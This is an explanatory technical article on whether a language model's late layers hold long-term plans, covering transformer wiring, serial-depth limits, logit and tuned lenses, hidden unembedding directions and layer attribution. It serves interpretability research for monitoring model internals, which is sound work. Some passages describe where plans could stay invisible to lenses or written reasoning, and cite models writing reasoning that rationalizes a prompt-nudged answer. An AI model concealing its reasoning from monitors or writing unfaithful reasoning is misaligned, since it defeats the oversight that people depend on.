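# How to test whether a language model's final layers carry long-term strategy or only refine the next-token prediction

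## The question and what a transformer's wiring already settles

A language model continues text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every token in a fixed vocabulary, often of about 100,000 entries. A sampling step picks one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each token passes through a stack of similar layers. Small models have about two dozen layers, and some large ones have 80 or more. The model's best guess at the next token can often be read well before the final layer. The remaining layers still do a lot of computation, and its purpose is not obvious.

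The refinement hypothesis is that the late layers (roughly the last third) only change the probabilities of the next token. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, came to this view of Llama 3.1 70B, an 80-layer model from Meta, partly because skipping layers in its second half barely changed the predictions for later tokens. The rival strategy hypothesis is that the late layers also hold information about where the text is heading, perhaps a word, a conclusion or an aim that the text reaches dozens or hundreds of tokens later, and that the later text depends on this information.

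The answer matters to anyone who monitors a model's internal states. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, reported in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that OpenAI can rely less and less on reading its models' written reasoning, and saw promise in monitors with direct access to network internals. Designers of such a monitor must choose which layers it reads. If the late layers only refine the next-token prediction, reading them will reveal little else, but if they carry strategy, a monitor that skips them will miss that information.

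### The parts of a transformer

Each token enters the model as a vector, a list of several thousand numbers that the model looks up in a table. That vector starts the residual stream at the token's position. Every layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in, so the stream at the top is the sum of the starting vector and everything the layers have contributed. Write $h_t^l$ for the residual stream at position $t$ after layer $l$, with $h_t^0$ for the starting vector. Leaving out a rescaling step, layer $l$ does this:

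$$a_t^l = \text{Attention}_l(h_1^{l-1}, \dots, h_t^{l-1})$$

$$h_t^l = h_t^{l-1} + a_t^l + \text{FF}_l(h_t^{l-1} + a_t^l)$$

FF is the feed-forward part, a small neural network that processes each position separately. Attention moves information between positions. For every position, a layer computes a key and a value from its input, which is the stream output by the layer below. At position $t$, the layer also computes a query, compares it with the keys of position $t$ and all earlier positions, and takes a weighted sum of the corresponding values, giving more weight to those whose keys match the query well. Because attention never uses later positions, later tokens cannot change the keys and values of earlier ones, and in practice the software stores them for reuse.

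Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024) point out in *Attend First, Consolidate Later* that a layer can access earlier tokens only through keys and values. They also note that each hidden state is therefore used both in the computation for the current token and to supply keys and values that future tokens can attend to. Refining the next-token prediction involves the first use, while carrying long-term strategy mostly involves the second.

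After the last layer, a fixed matrix called the unembedding turns the residual stream into a score (a logit) for each token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. Position $t$ holds token $t$ and predicts token $t+1$.

### Where a layer's output can go

Every layer above $l$ can use the output of layer $l$ at position $t$, both at that position and at later ones. Later positions get it through attention, starting with the keys and values that layer $l+1$ computes at position $t$. Layers $1$ to $l$ at later positions cannot use it, because no connection in the network runs from a higher layer to a lower one.

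The final layer, $L$, can affect later positions only through the sampled token, because there is no layer $L+1$ to compute keys and values from its output. The unembedding converts that output into probabilities, one token is sampled from them, and that token enters at the bottom of the stack at the next position. Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026), in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, calculate that a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most $\log_2 100{,}000$, or about 17 bits. For comparison, a residual stream of 8,192 numbers at 16 bits each takes up 131,072 bits of storage. *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* (2020) had already described this restriction and proposed a redesigned transformer without it.

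The final layer has even less influence at prompt positions. The prompt already supplies the next token at every position except the last, so the model's predictions at those positions go unused. Any plan the model forms while reading a long question must therefore reach later positions through keys and values, and must be present before the final layer's output.

Pretraining also teaches the final layer only to predict the next token. The text is fixed in advance, so the final layer's output at position $t$ affects the model's error in predicting token $t+1$ but not its errors at later positions. Lower layers also receive a training signal from those later errors, through keys and values. Reinforcement learning complicates this because it rewards whole sampled answers, so it can teach the final layer to prefer tokens that tend to work out well many steps later. This learned preference, stored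 in the weights, could look strategic even if the model doesn't represent any future words.

#### Steps left, and why distance hardly counts

So the wiring rules out a hidden route from the final layer to later text. For the layer ten below it, the wiring limits only how many sequential computations can still build on its output, since ten layers remain. That output can still affect distant text, because attention reaches a position 500 tokens back as directly as the previous one, in a single layer.

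In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) break a network into elementary operations on at most two numbers and count the operations on the longest path that never passes through readable text. In a transformer, such a path can go up a layer or across to a later position but never down, so the number of layers sets its length. Text length matters only because adding $T$ terms in pairs takes about $\log_2 T$ rounds. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, they obtain an upper bound of $11{,}322 + 20 \log_2 T$ operations. Increasing the text 128-fold, from 1,024 tokens to 131,072, raises this bound by 1.2 percent.

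A four-layer model is small enough to examine completely. We can give it the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is", which *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) uses. The natural continuation is "an accountant", and choosing "an" over "a" requires some information about the noun that follows.

Suppose the idea "accountant" first appears in the output of layer 2, at the position of "is". Layers 3 and 4 at that position can use it to favour "an". Once "an" is in the text, the model computes a new position, where layers 1 and 2 work without the stored idea. Layer 3's attention can fetch it from "is", and layers 3 and 4 can turn it into a high score for "accountant". If the text had continued with "an experienced and rather tired", layer 3 at "tired" could have fetched the idea just as easily.

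If the idea "accountant" first appears in layer 3's output, only layer 4 can read it at later positions. Layer 4 has one round of attention and one feed-forward step, which is enough to copy a word into the output but not to work something out from the word and then use the result to look up something else. If "accountant" first appears in layer 4's output, it can only affect the scores for the current token, and the model has to work it out again from the text at the next position.

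| Layer that first holds the idea | Layers that can use its output at the same position | Layers that can fetch it at later positions | Layers left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 3, 4 | 3, 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | none (unembedding only) | none (sampled token only) | 0 |

In an 80-layer model, the last third runs from layer 54 to layer 80. Layer 54 has 26 layers above it, layer 79 has one, and layer 80 has none. The wiring therefore prevents only layer 80, one of these 27 layers, from passing anything on. The other 26 can pass information on, but through fewer layers the closer they are to the top.

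How much is 20 layers worth? A formula from Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, gives a rough idea. For a standard transformer with $L$ layers, a residual stream of width $d$ and a text of $S$ tokens, they put the depth at about

$$L \cdot (4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17)$$

With 80 layers, a width of 8,192 and 131,072 tokens, that comes to 86 operations per layer and 6,880 in all, so about 1,720 remain after a plan is first written at layer 60. Most of these are additions inside matrix multiplications, so the count makes the remaining computation sound larger than it is. Still, 20 layers can do a fair amount of computation, and the diagram alone doesn't show that layer 60 cannot take part in planning.

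The same budget limits how many times a model can revise a plan without writing it into the text. Suppose that layer 60 writes a plan at position $t$. Every later position can read that plan unchanged, as long as its attention reaches back that far. But if position $t+1$ reads the plan and revises it, the revised version is stored at layer 61 or higher. The next revision is stored at layer 62 or higher, and the twentieth is in the final layer's output, where no later position can read it. A fixed intention can therefore persist in the late layers over hundreds of tokens, but a train of thought that keeps building on its own last state has to go through the text.

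The model could work out the same plan afresh at every position, in its lower layers, from the text so far. Any test has to account for this, because a plan that the model rebuilds 200 times looks much the same from outside as one it made once and kept.

The shortage of remaining layers does cause failures in practice. Tirosh and colleagues cite work from 2024 by Biran and colleagues on questions that need two look-ups in a row. Models sometimes completed the first look-up too late for the layers above to do the second, and copying the late result back into an earlier layer corrected up to 66 percent of the failures. There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that a few layers can do much planning from scratch. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that, under widely believed conjectures, shallow circuits cannot solve planning in Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of choosing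 actions over time. (This concerns the general problem as it grows large. Holding on to one rhyme word or one noun is far easier.)

### What counts as a plan

A researcher may be able to read a later word from a model's internal state even when the model isn't planning. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A classifier could predict many future tokens from that model's states, yet the task requires no planning. They instead propose two causal conditions that a model must meet to count as planning.

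Forward planning requires an internal representation at one position that causes a particular word or idea to appear several tokens later. Backward planning requires that the model also use that representation to choose the words in between, so that they lead up to the goal. For example, a model can plan forward without planning backward when it writes "The capital of Texas is Austin". It may well represent "Austin" when it reaches "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop it from producing "Austin" two tokens later, which would satisfy the forward condition. To satisfy the backward condition, the representation must also have caused the word "is", which is unlikely because "is" would follow whatever the capital was.

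*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) defines planning slightly differently. Its definition of forward planning requires only that earlier positions encode properties of the goal. Causation is part of a separate notion, successful planning, which requires the words in between to make the goal word more likely. The causal version is safer here, because late layers contain plenty of readable information that the model may never use. The paper also distinguishes explicit plans, which the model writes out, from implicit plans, which exist in hidden activations and are the subject of the dispute about late layers.

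### Three questions in place of one

The question "Do the late layers carry strategy?" covers three things a late layer might do. It might form a plan that was not present in the layers below, pass a plan on to later positions, or use a plan formed in a lower layer or earlier in the text to choose the current token. Each possibility needs its own experiment, and the two hypotheses make different predictions about all three.

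| | Refinement predicts | Strategy predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Forming a plan | Any usable information about later words is already present below the late layers, which add none of their own | Late layers contain information about later words that lower layers lacked, and altering it alters the later text |
| Passing a plan on | Replacing late-layer states at earlier positions leaves later text alone, provided the tokens in between stay the same | The same replacement changes later text, even though the tokens in between stay the same |
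| Applying a plan | Swapping the plan lower down, while keeping the current best guesses for the next token, does not change what late layers add to the scores | The swap changes what late layers add, in favour of words that lead to the new goal |

The proviso about the tokens in between matters because any change to a late layer can change the sampled token, and a different token will change the rest of the text under either hypothesis. Letting the text run freely after the intervention therefore shows only that tokens affect what follows, which doesn't distinguish the two hypotheses.

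Applying a plan is hard to classify as either carrying strategy or refining the next-token guess. A late layer that turns a stored "accountant" into a preference for "an" affects only the current token's probabilities, as refinement does, but it responds to a word that has not appeared yet. The test's prediction therefore concerns what happens when the plan changes and the current guess does not. This experiment is hard to run cleanly because the residual stream holds both the plan and the guess.

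A transformer's wiring places different limits on applying, passing on and forming a plan. Every layer can apply a plan, including the final one, whose attention reads what the layer below it wrote at all earlier positions. Every layer except the final one can also pass a plan on. The final layer could in principle compute something about a distant word, but that word could influence only the choice of the present token, so whatever the final layer formed would not meet the condition for forward planning.

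The answers may also differ, because a model could form its plans in the middle layers and apply them in the late ones. The wiring gives some reason to expect this. In an 80-layer model, 40 layers at every later position can use a plan written at layer 40, but only 5 can use one written at layer 75. Training tends to favour whatever lowers the error, and an earlier plan is more useful. But a model might still form some plans late because it could not work them out sooner.

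### Where the derivation changes

The argument so far applies to a standard transformer that produces text without intermediate notes. Several common or emerging designs violate one of the argument's assumptions.

Current reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Each sampled token is fed back in at the first layer and can use every layer again, so a written plan can't run out of layers. A thousand tokens of reasoning can carry up to about 17,000 bits. The final layer is then involved in long-term strategy, in the modest sense that it is the last layer to affect which words go into the plan. By the measure of Sheffield and colleagues, a whole session of written reasoning has the same hidden depth as a single pass through the layers, even if the model also keeps textual notes or exchanges text with other agents.

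This means an experimenter has to keep the written plan fixed, or do without one, before attributing any planning to hidden states. But the written reasoning doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer. Maar and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Turpin and colleagues that models nudged by a prompt towards a wrong answer often wrote reasoning that rationalized it. Newer reasoning models have since shown the same effect. In these cases, the model seems to hold the answer implicitly while it writes the steps that supposedly lead to it, which is backward planning within an explicit plan.

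A looped transformer runs the same layers more than once. Of two open models in Raschka's September 2026 guide to the technique, Nanbeige4.2-3B passes each token through 22 layers twice, for 44 layer applications, and Ouro-Thinking 2.6B passes it through 48 layers four times, for 192. In Nanbeige, each pass keeps its own keys and values, so the derivation still holds if one counts layer applications instead of layers. But layer 22 has 22 applications above it on the first pass and none on the second, so an experiment that names only the layer is ambiguous. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes a model whose user can choose the number of passes when running it, so "the last third" has no fixed location.

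Sharing keys and values between passes would cause a bigger problem. If the first pass at a new position can read what a later pass stored at an earlier position, information moves from a later pass to an earlier one without going through a token, and the budget no longer sets a limit over a long text. Raschka reports that the Nanbeige developers tried this and found that the model performed worse.

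Outsiders may not know which case applies to a closed model. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future...*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses looping in part of its architecture, but OpenAI had not officially confirmed this when Raschka wrote. Pachocki has said that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Raschka observes that this would also fit a model that has more ordinary layers instead of looping.

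Some designs deliberately remove the restriction on the final layer. In COCONUT, a 2024 method from Meta, the model can take its final hidden state as its next input in place of a sampled token. The final layer can then pass its full state to the next step, and each step adds another pass through all the layers. An 80-layer model that takes 50 such steps runs through 4,000 layers in sequence before it produces any readable text.

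Tirosh and colleagues built a related model, LIFT, which feeds back the sampled token together with the probabilities of the 1,024 most likely next tokens. They tested small versions on tracking five objects through a series of rearrangements. An ordinary two-layer transformer, even with eight times the usual training, solved sequences of up to 6 rearrangements but did no better than chance on sequences of 12 or more. A two-layer LIFT model that learned from a recurrent teacher on sequences of at most 16 reached 96 percent accuracy on sequences of 32. The two hypotheses are harder to tell apart in a model like this, because later positions receive the refined next-token probabilities.

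**Recurrent layers.** Some models replace part of their attention with layers that keep a running memory and update it at every token. As Brown-Cohen and colleagues show, hidden paths in such a model still never go down. But they can run sideways within one layer for the length of the text, so depth also grows with distance. The open-weight model Kimi-K3 has layers of this kind, and Sheffield and colleagues found that it has markedly more depth per layer than standard transformers. With such layers, a silent revision doesn't have to use up a layer, so the limit of 20 revisions from layer 60 does not apply.

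## Reading the prediction at each layer with the logit lens

The easiest experiment on the late layers requires no training and no change to the model. The experimenter takes the residual stream after an intermediate layer, treats it as the final layer's output, and finds which next token it makes most likely. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced this method as the logit lens in *interpreting GPT* (2020) and tried it on a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with 48 layers, a residual stream of 1,600 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

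The intermediate readings were often wrong but plausible. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the top token at some layers was "oreceptor" before it became "oregressive". After "model with 175", the top token was first "million" and then a comma, though the text continued with "billion". The earliest layers gave either nonsense or words of roughly the right kind. By the middle of the stack, the model's final choice was usually among the leading candidates, and the later layers mostly adjusted their order and probabilities. This description is an early form of the refinement hypothesis, though nostalgebraist warned that the lens shows only part of what happens in the model.

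### The two formulas

To use the logit lens, run the model once on a stretch of text and keep the residual stream $h_t^l$ for every position $t$ and layer $l$. Then compute

$$q_t^l = \text{softmax}\big(W_U \, \text{Norm}(h_t^l)\big)$$

Here $W_U$ is the unembedding, Norm is the rescaling step just before it, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. At the final layer $L$, the formula gives the model's actual output, $p_t = q_t^L$.

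Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, show what the shortcut leaves out. Write $u_t^j$ for everything that layer $j$ adds to the stream at position $t$. The final state is then

$$h_t^L = h_t^l + \sum_{j=l+1}^{L} u_t^j$$

and the logit lens sets the sum to zero. The reading at layer 60 of an 80-layer model is therefore the output of a 60-layer model made by deleting the top 20 layers.

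The logit lens treats the remaining layers as if they added zero, which is a poor approximation. If those layers add a similar vector on every text, leaving it out distorts the scores, because the unembedding was trained with that vector present. Belrose and colleagues measured the distortion in GPT-Neo-2.7B by averaging each token's probability over many positions and comparing the averages with those of the final layer. For most layers the gap was 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the final outputs of the very small Pythia 160M and the much larger Pythia 12B differ by 0.0068 bits. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens often predicted the token the model had just read.

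Their remedy, the tuned lens, trains a correction for each layer:

$$\text{TunedLens}_l(h_t^l) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U \, \text{Norm}(A_l h_t^l + b_l)\big)$$

The vector $b_l$ makes up for the average contribution of the missing layers. The square matrix $A_l$ converts the coordinates used at layer $l$ to those used by the unembedding. Training adjusts only $A_l$ and $b_l$, to bring the reading as close as possible to the model's final distribution. Belrose and colleagues used 250 training steps of about 262,000 tokens each, and could train the lenses for a whole model in under an hour on eight A40 graphics cards. A lens trained on one model also worked reasonably well on a fine-tuned version of it.

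They also checked that the lens relies on the same features as the model. In Pythia 410M, they searched for the directions in layer 18 whose removal changed the lens's output most, then removed those directions from the model itself. Directions with a larger effect on the lens's output generally had a larger effect on the model's output too (a rank correlation of 0.89), and every direction that was important for the lens was also important for the model.

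### What to plot

A heat map of top tokens is good for exploring a single sentence, but comparing models or layers requires numerical metrics, and four are useful.

| Quantity | Definition at position $t$ and layer $l$ | Value at the final layer |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence from the final distribution | $\sum_v p_t(v) \log_2 \frac{p_t(v)}{q_t^l(v)}$, in bits, over all tokens $v$ | 0 |
| Overlap of the top tokens | Share of the model's final top $k$ tokens (say, $k=5$) that are also in the lens's top $k$ | 1 |
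| Flip rate | Share of positions where the lens's top token differs from the model's final one | 0 |
| Prediction depth | First layer from which the top token never changes again | Not applicable |

The divergence is the most complete of these measures because it uses the whole distribution, but it isn't a distance. nostalgebraist added this correction after readers objected to a description of the stream as jumping most of the way to the output in the first layer. Prediction depth is the layer at which a token takes first place for good. If a token reaches first place at layer 10, loses it at layer 15 and regains it for good at layer 30, its prediction depth is 30, while a plot of first arrivals would put it at 10.

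The choice of lens can change the conclusion. For each question, Belrose and colleagues compared prediction depth in Pythia 12B with how late in training the model's answer stopped changing. With the tuned lens, the correlation was positive on all 11 tasks they report, so examples that took longer to learn also tended to need more layers. With the logit lens, it was negative on two of them. On one of those two, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing, the correlation was −0.34 with the logit lens and 0.59 with the tuned lens.

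If the final layers only refine the prediction, the divergence should fall smoothly towards zero, the overlap should be high by the start of the late layers, and the top token should rarely change after that. Csordás and colleagues used such curves for Llama 3.1 70B as part of their case for refinement. An average over all positions can mislead, though, because words like "the" and "of" make up a large share of any text.

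### Frequent words first, then the right ones

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) split the curves by kind of word. They applied tuned lenses to four open models (GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B) while the models continued English Wikipedia passages cut off at random points. They also sorted each model's vocabulary by how often each token occurs in Wikipedia. The ten most frequent tokens make up about a quarter of the text.

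In the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75 percent of the top-ranked tokens were among the ten most frequent tokens. In the model's final predictions, the share was about a third. Nearly 80 percent of the first layer's predictions from this group had changed by the final layer, as had close to 100 percent of those from outside the 1,000 most frequent tokens. Llama3-8B showed a similar pattern. Gupta and colleagues call this "guess-then-refine." Early layers have gathered little context, so the best available guess is a common word, which later layers replace with one that fits.

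The untrained logit lens shows nearly the opposite pattern, with rare tokens dominating the early layers, so the researchers checked whether the tuned lens was creating the pattern it showed. They first compared each token's average probability at each layer with its average in the final output. The tuned lens matched the final averages, while the logit lens gave frequent tokens far too little probability in early layers. They then retrained the tuned lens with the influence of the word "the" on training cut by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most common top token in early layers. They also argue that a bias from the training method should appear at every layer, because each layer's lens is trained separately in the same way, yet frequent words dominate only the early layers.

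This makes a lopsided training signal an unlikely cause. It is less clear that the guesses come from the model rather than the lens. When a state contains little information the lens can use, a trained lens with an offset $b_l$ will tend to predict words by their overall frequency, even if the state contains no guess. The retraining result is evidence against this explanation for "the", but Gupta and colleagues reweighted only that word.

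For the late layers, the breakdown by word type is more informative. Both Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B have 32 layers, so their last third begins at about layer 22.

| What the model is about to produce | Average layer at which the token first ranks top |
|---|---|
| Determiners such as "the" | About 5 in both models |
| Nouns, verbs and adjectives | Close to 20 in both |
| A fact whose answer is one token | About 15 in Pythia-6.9B, 20 in Llama3-8B |
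| The first token of a longer answer | About 25 in both |

So the typical word has already reached first place before the late layers begin, but the first token of a long answer typically has not. Once that token is written, the rest reach first place in much earlier layers. For three-token answers in Pythia-6.9B, the first token reached first place at about layer 27 on average, the second at about layer 20 and the third at about layer 12.

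Gupta and colleagues suggest that the first token may take longer because the model has to anticipate the tokens that complete the answer. That would be a form of forward planning in the late layers. But the first token may simply be harder to get right, because "New" begins many place names and names that need several tokens tend to be rarer. For facts the models got wrong, Gupta and colleagues found that multi-token answers took no more layers than single-token ones. The lens can show that the first token appeared in a late layer, but not whether the model was also computing "York" and "City" at that point.

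They found that the layers divided the work differently when the model had to choose from a fixed list. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge with options A to D, the valid letters rose to the top ranks within roughly the first half of the layers, and the remaining layers chose among them. On a sentiment task, Pythia-6.9B on average favoured "positive" up to the last layer. Refinement in this sense can include picking the answer.

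An experiment that doesn't use a lens supports this result. Gupta and colleagues took the hidden state at the answer position of a sentiment question and inserted it at the same layer while the model was answering an MMLU question. The model still answered with a letter when they did this in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it in a later one. In three of the four models, this switch happened at about the layer where the tuned lens first ranked all the valid options at the top. In Llama3-8B it did not, apparently because "neutral", which was not an option, also ranked near the top. The lens therefore tracks something the model uses, at least for predicting the next token.

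### Three phases in the geometry

A lens can also show where in the residual stream the next-token information sits. In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) trained tuned lenses for eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They wrote each correction as $I + A_l$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves the state unchanged. They then found the directions on which $A_l$ acts most strongly and measured how similar these were between neighbouring layers. A score of 1 means that the two layers share the same set of directions, and 0 means that the sets are at right angles.

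In every model, similarity rose, stayed nearly level and then fell. Lombardo and colleagues used the two bends in the curve to mark three phases.

| Phase | Average share of depth | What happens | Final token ranked first by the tuned lens | By the logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeding Multiplexing | 20% | Layers add new directions and a set of candidates appears | 20% of positions, rising to 35% | About 1% |
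| Hoisting Overriding | 59% | One candidate gains on the others while the directions stay stable | Rises to about 56% | 3–10% |
| Focal Convergence | 21% | Large updates along few directions write the winner in the form the unembedding reads | Higher still | 30–50% |

In the last phase, the vector each layer adds grows up to tenfold in length, and the feed-forward parts contribute more than attention. This fits refinement well, and these layers seem mainly to convert an answer into output.

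The last phase is shorter than the last third of the model, and its length hardly changes with depth. In the Qwen models, almost all the extra layers went into the middle phase, where candidate tokens are still competing. The middle phase therefore takes up more of the last third in deeper models. Averaging over "the late layers" of a deep model mixes two kinds of processing, so it is better to report the two phases separately.

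Lombardo and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational, since they didn't intervene on any of the models. The chosen directions also may not be where the state holds most predictive information. The lens adds $A_l$ to the identity, so it passes the whole state to the unembedding, and the strongest directions of $A_l$ show only where the state needs most correction.

### Why a smooth curve leaves the question open

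The two right-hand columns of that table describe the same models on the same text, but the answer appears abruptly near the top under the logit lens and builds from the first layer under the tuned lens. The results differ because layers can represent the same information in different coordinates. As nostalgebraist had already noted, a model could rotate its residual stream at every layer, undo the rotation at the end and still compute exactly the same function, while the logit lens showed gibberish. Real models do drift in this way to some extent, and $A_l$ partly corrects for it.

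The tuned lens's correction is trained only to match the next-token distribution, so it only covers information about the next token. If a state also holds the subject of the next paragraph, but that doesn't help predict the next token, nothing in the training teaches the lens to read it. *PatchLens* (2026), a paper on explaining these tools to non-experts, makes the general point that information a model relies on later may never appear as a top-ranked token.

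Stopping at a layer also removes the later layers that might have used a plan. Suppose layer 55 of an 80-layer model stores "accountant" and layer 70 uses it to favour "an". The lens shows "a" up to layer 69 and "an" from layer 70 onwards. A model that merely corrected its grammar at layer 70 would produce the same readings. If the stored word only matters at later positions, the curve at this position won't show it.

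A measurement by Belrose and colleagues is consistent with either view. In Pythia 6.9B, they compared each layer's contribution with the direction that would most quickly reduce the prediction error. At every layer, the contribution pointed at least slightly in that direction 95 percent of the time or more, which is good evidence that layers steadily improve the prediction. But the cosine between the two never exceeded 0.05, so at most 0.25 percent of the contribution's squared length lay along that direction. This alignment is much stronger than chance would produce in a space this large, but most of the contribution could still carry other content.

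The lens is more useful when it shows something unexpected. *What do your logits know?* (2026) cites work in which lens readings contained facts that the model had been told to keep secret. If a word ranks high at a middle layer and then appears in the text ten tokens later, that is a lead worth testing, but finding no such word is only weak evidence that the model has no long-term strategy.

### A worked example of a plan the lens cannot see

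Consider two prompts, "Someone who flies planes is" and "Someone who bakes bread is". In both cases the next token is "a", and the noun follows after that. Suppose a toy model has four layers, a residual stream of three numbers and a vocabulary of three tokens. Its unembedding has one row each for "a", "pilot" and "baker":

$$W_U = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 5 & 0 \\ 0 & -5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

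The third column is all zeros, so the third number in the stream doesn't contribute to any score. We assume the rescaling step divides a vector by its length.

At "is", layer 2 sets the third number in the stream to 4 if the noun will be "pilot" and to −4 if it will be "baker". Layers 3 and 4 don't change that number, but they increase the first one, which favours "a". After layer 3, the stream for the first prompt is (3, 0, 4). Its length is 5, so rescaling gives (0.6, 0, 0.8), and the scores are 3, 0 and 0. The probability of "a" is $e^3/(e^3+2)$, or 0.91. For the second prompt, the rescaled stream is (0.6, 0, −0.8) and the scores are again 3, 0 and 0.

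| Layer | Stream when "pilot" is stored | Stream when "baker" is stored | Lens probability of "a", both cases | Divergence from final output, both cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (1, 0, 4) | (1, 0, −4) | 0.63 | 0.53 bits |
| 3 | (3, 0, 4) | (3, 0, −4) | 0.91 | 0.05 bits |
| 4 | (7.5, 0, 4) | (7.5, 0, −4) | 0.98 | 0 bits |

This curve is a clear example of refinement. The correct token ranks first from layer 2 onward, its probability grows, and "pilot" and "baker" are tied at every layer.

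Now "a" enters the text and the model computes a new position. Suppose its first three layers produce (−3, 0, 0), which stands for "a noun comes next". The lens gives "pilot" and "baker" 0.50 each. Layer 4's attention, which was idle at "is", now looks back and puts all its weight there. It reads the rescaled state that layer 3 left, (0.6, 0, 0.8), and multiplies it by

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 5 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

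The result is (0, 4, 0), which moves the hidden number into the second place, which the unembedding uses to compute the scores. Adding it to the stream gives (−3, 4, 0). After rescaling, the scores are −3 for "a", 4 for "pilot" and −4 for "baker", and the probability of "pilot" is 0.999. If −4 is stored at "is" instead, "baker" has a probability of 0.999.

Setting every entry of $M$ to zero changes nothing in the table, because the states at "is" don't depend on $M$. But the model then outputs "pilot" or "baker" at random. The same curve can therefore come from a model that uses a stored word to choose its later text or from one that has no working plan.

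A tuned lens wouldn't help here. Both prompts lead to "a", so using the third number wouldn't improve its predictions in training. If the two nouns had been "accountant" and "baker", that number would help predict "an" or "a", and the tuned lens could learn to use it. It would then show the article earlier, but still not the noun. A probe trained to predict the later word could read the number directly. In principle, the Jacobian lens could too, because it accounts for effects on later outputs.

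The hidden number changes the lens's probabilities but not the order of the tokens, so the order gives no hint of what is stored. If layer 2 had stored nothing, the stream after layer 3 would be (3, 0, 0), and the probability of "a" would be 0.99 instead of 0.91. The stored number takes up part of the vector's length, which shrinks the other entries when the model rescales the vector.

### Hidden directions in real models

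Real unembeddings have directions that come close to that column of zeros. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues found in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) that GPT-2 Small's unembedding barely responds to about a dozen directions in the 768-dimensional stream. Some neurons in the final layer write almost exclusively to these directions. As in the toy model, they act through the rescaling step, so they change how confident the prediction is with little effect on which token ranks first. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) cites earlier evidence that such directions account for a substantial part of the stream's length.

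*Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) examined the 5 percent of directions to which the unembedding responds least in Meta's LLaMa2 models, and found that their main use is to mark the first token of the text. Attention has to put its weight somewhere even when no earlier token is relevant, and these models put the surplus on that first token. Cancedda had started from an idea similar to storing plans in these hidden directions, that a model might keep information needed over long distances where it would interfere least with the next token. When Cancedda swapped the hidden components between texts and left the first token alone, the model's average prediction error did not appear to depend on those components in particular.

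Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) found an effect that this average does not show. In *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, they also left the first token alone, but tested tasks in which the model must use earlier text. They gave Qwen3-8B strings of 64 random tokens followed by the same 64 tokens again, and swapped the hidden components between strings, four layers at a time. When the swap started anywhere from layer 4 to layer 20, copying accuracy on the second half fell nearly to zero. A control swap, in directions that do affect the unembedding's output, harmed predictions on ordinary text just as much but left copying largely intact.

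The same thing happened with passages that contradict common knowledge. Qwen3-8B normally ranked the passage's answer above a rival one 88 percent of the time. Scrambling the hidden components across positions in layers 20 to 23 reduced this to 22 percent, compared with 81 percent for the control. On questions about cities asked without a passage, accuracy fell only from 100 to 99 percent. The effect was smaller in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which fell from 83 to 65 percent on the passages.

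So information that has little effect on the unembedding's output can still determine what a model writes, and a test on ordinary text can miss it. nostalgebraist's original post may contain a small example of this. Given a text that repeats the phrase "when people say plasma", GPT-2 predicted the second "plasma" correctly, but the lens ranked it low until the last layers. The model must have stored the word at an earlier position and retrieved it late, much as the toy model does. In both cases, though, the stored information came from text already in the input. Kuleshova and colleagues also found the strongest effects in the early and middle layers, so their results show that the lens could miss a late-layer plan, but not that one exists.

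## Attributing the output to particular layers

The logit lens shows the layer at which a prediction becomes readable. Attribution methods calculate how much each layer contributed to a target that the experimenter picks, usually the score of the token that the model chose. The methods differ in which routes from a layer to the output they count, so the measured contribution of a late layer can vary widely between methods.

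### Direct logit attribution

The simplest method relies on the residual stream being a sum, which gives each layer's addition its own share of every score. Only the rescaling step gets in the way, because its divisor depends on the whole stream. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, therefore hold the divisor at the value it took in the ordinary run. If layer $j$ adds $u_t^j$ at position $t$, its direct credit for token $v$ is

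$$c_v^j = \frac{w_v \cdot (g \odot u_t^j)}{\sigma}$$

Here $w_v$ is the token's row of the unembedding, $\sigma$ is the divisor, and $g$ is a list of learned multipliers, one for each number in the stream. These credits and the starting vector's share add up to the token's score.

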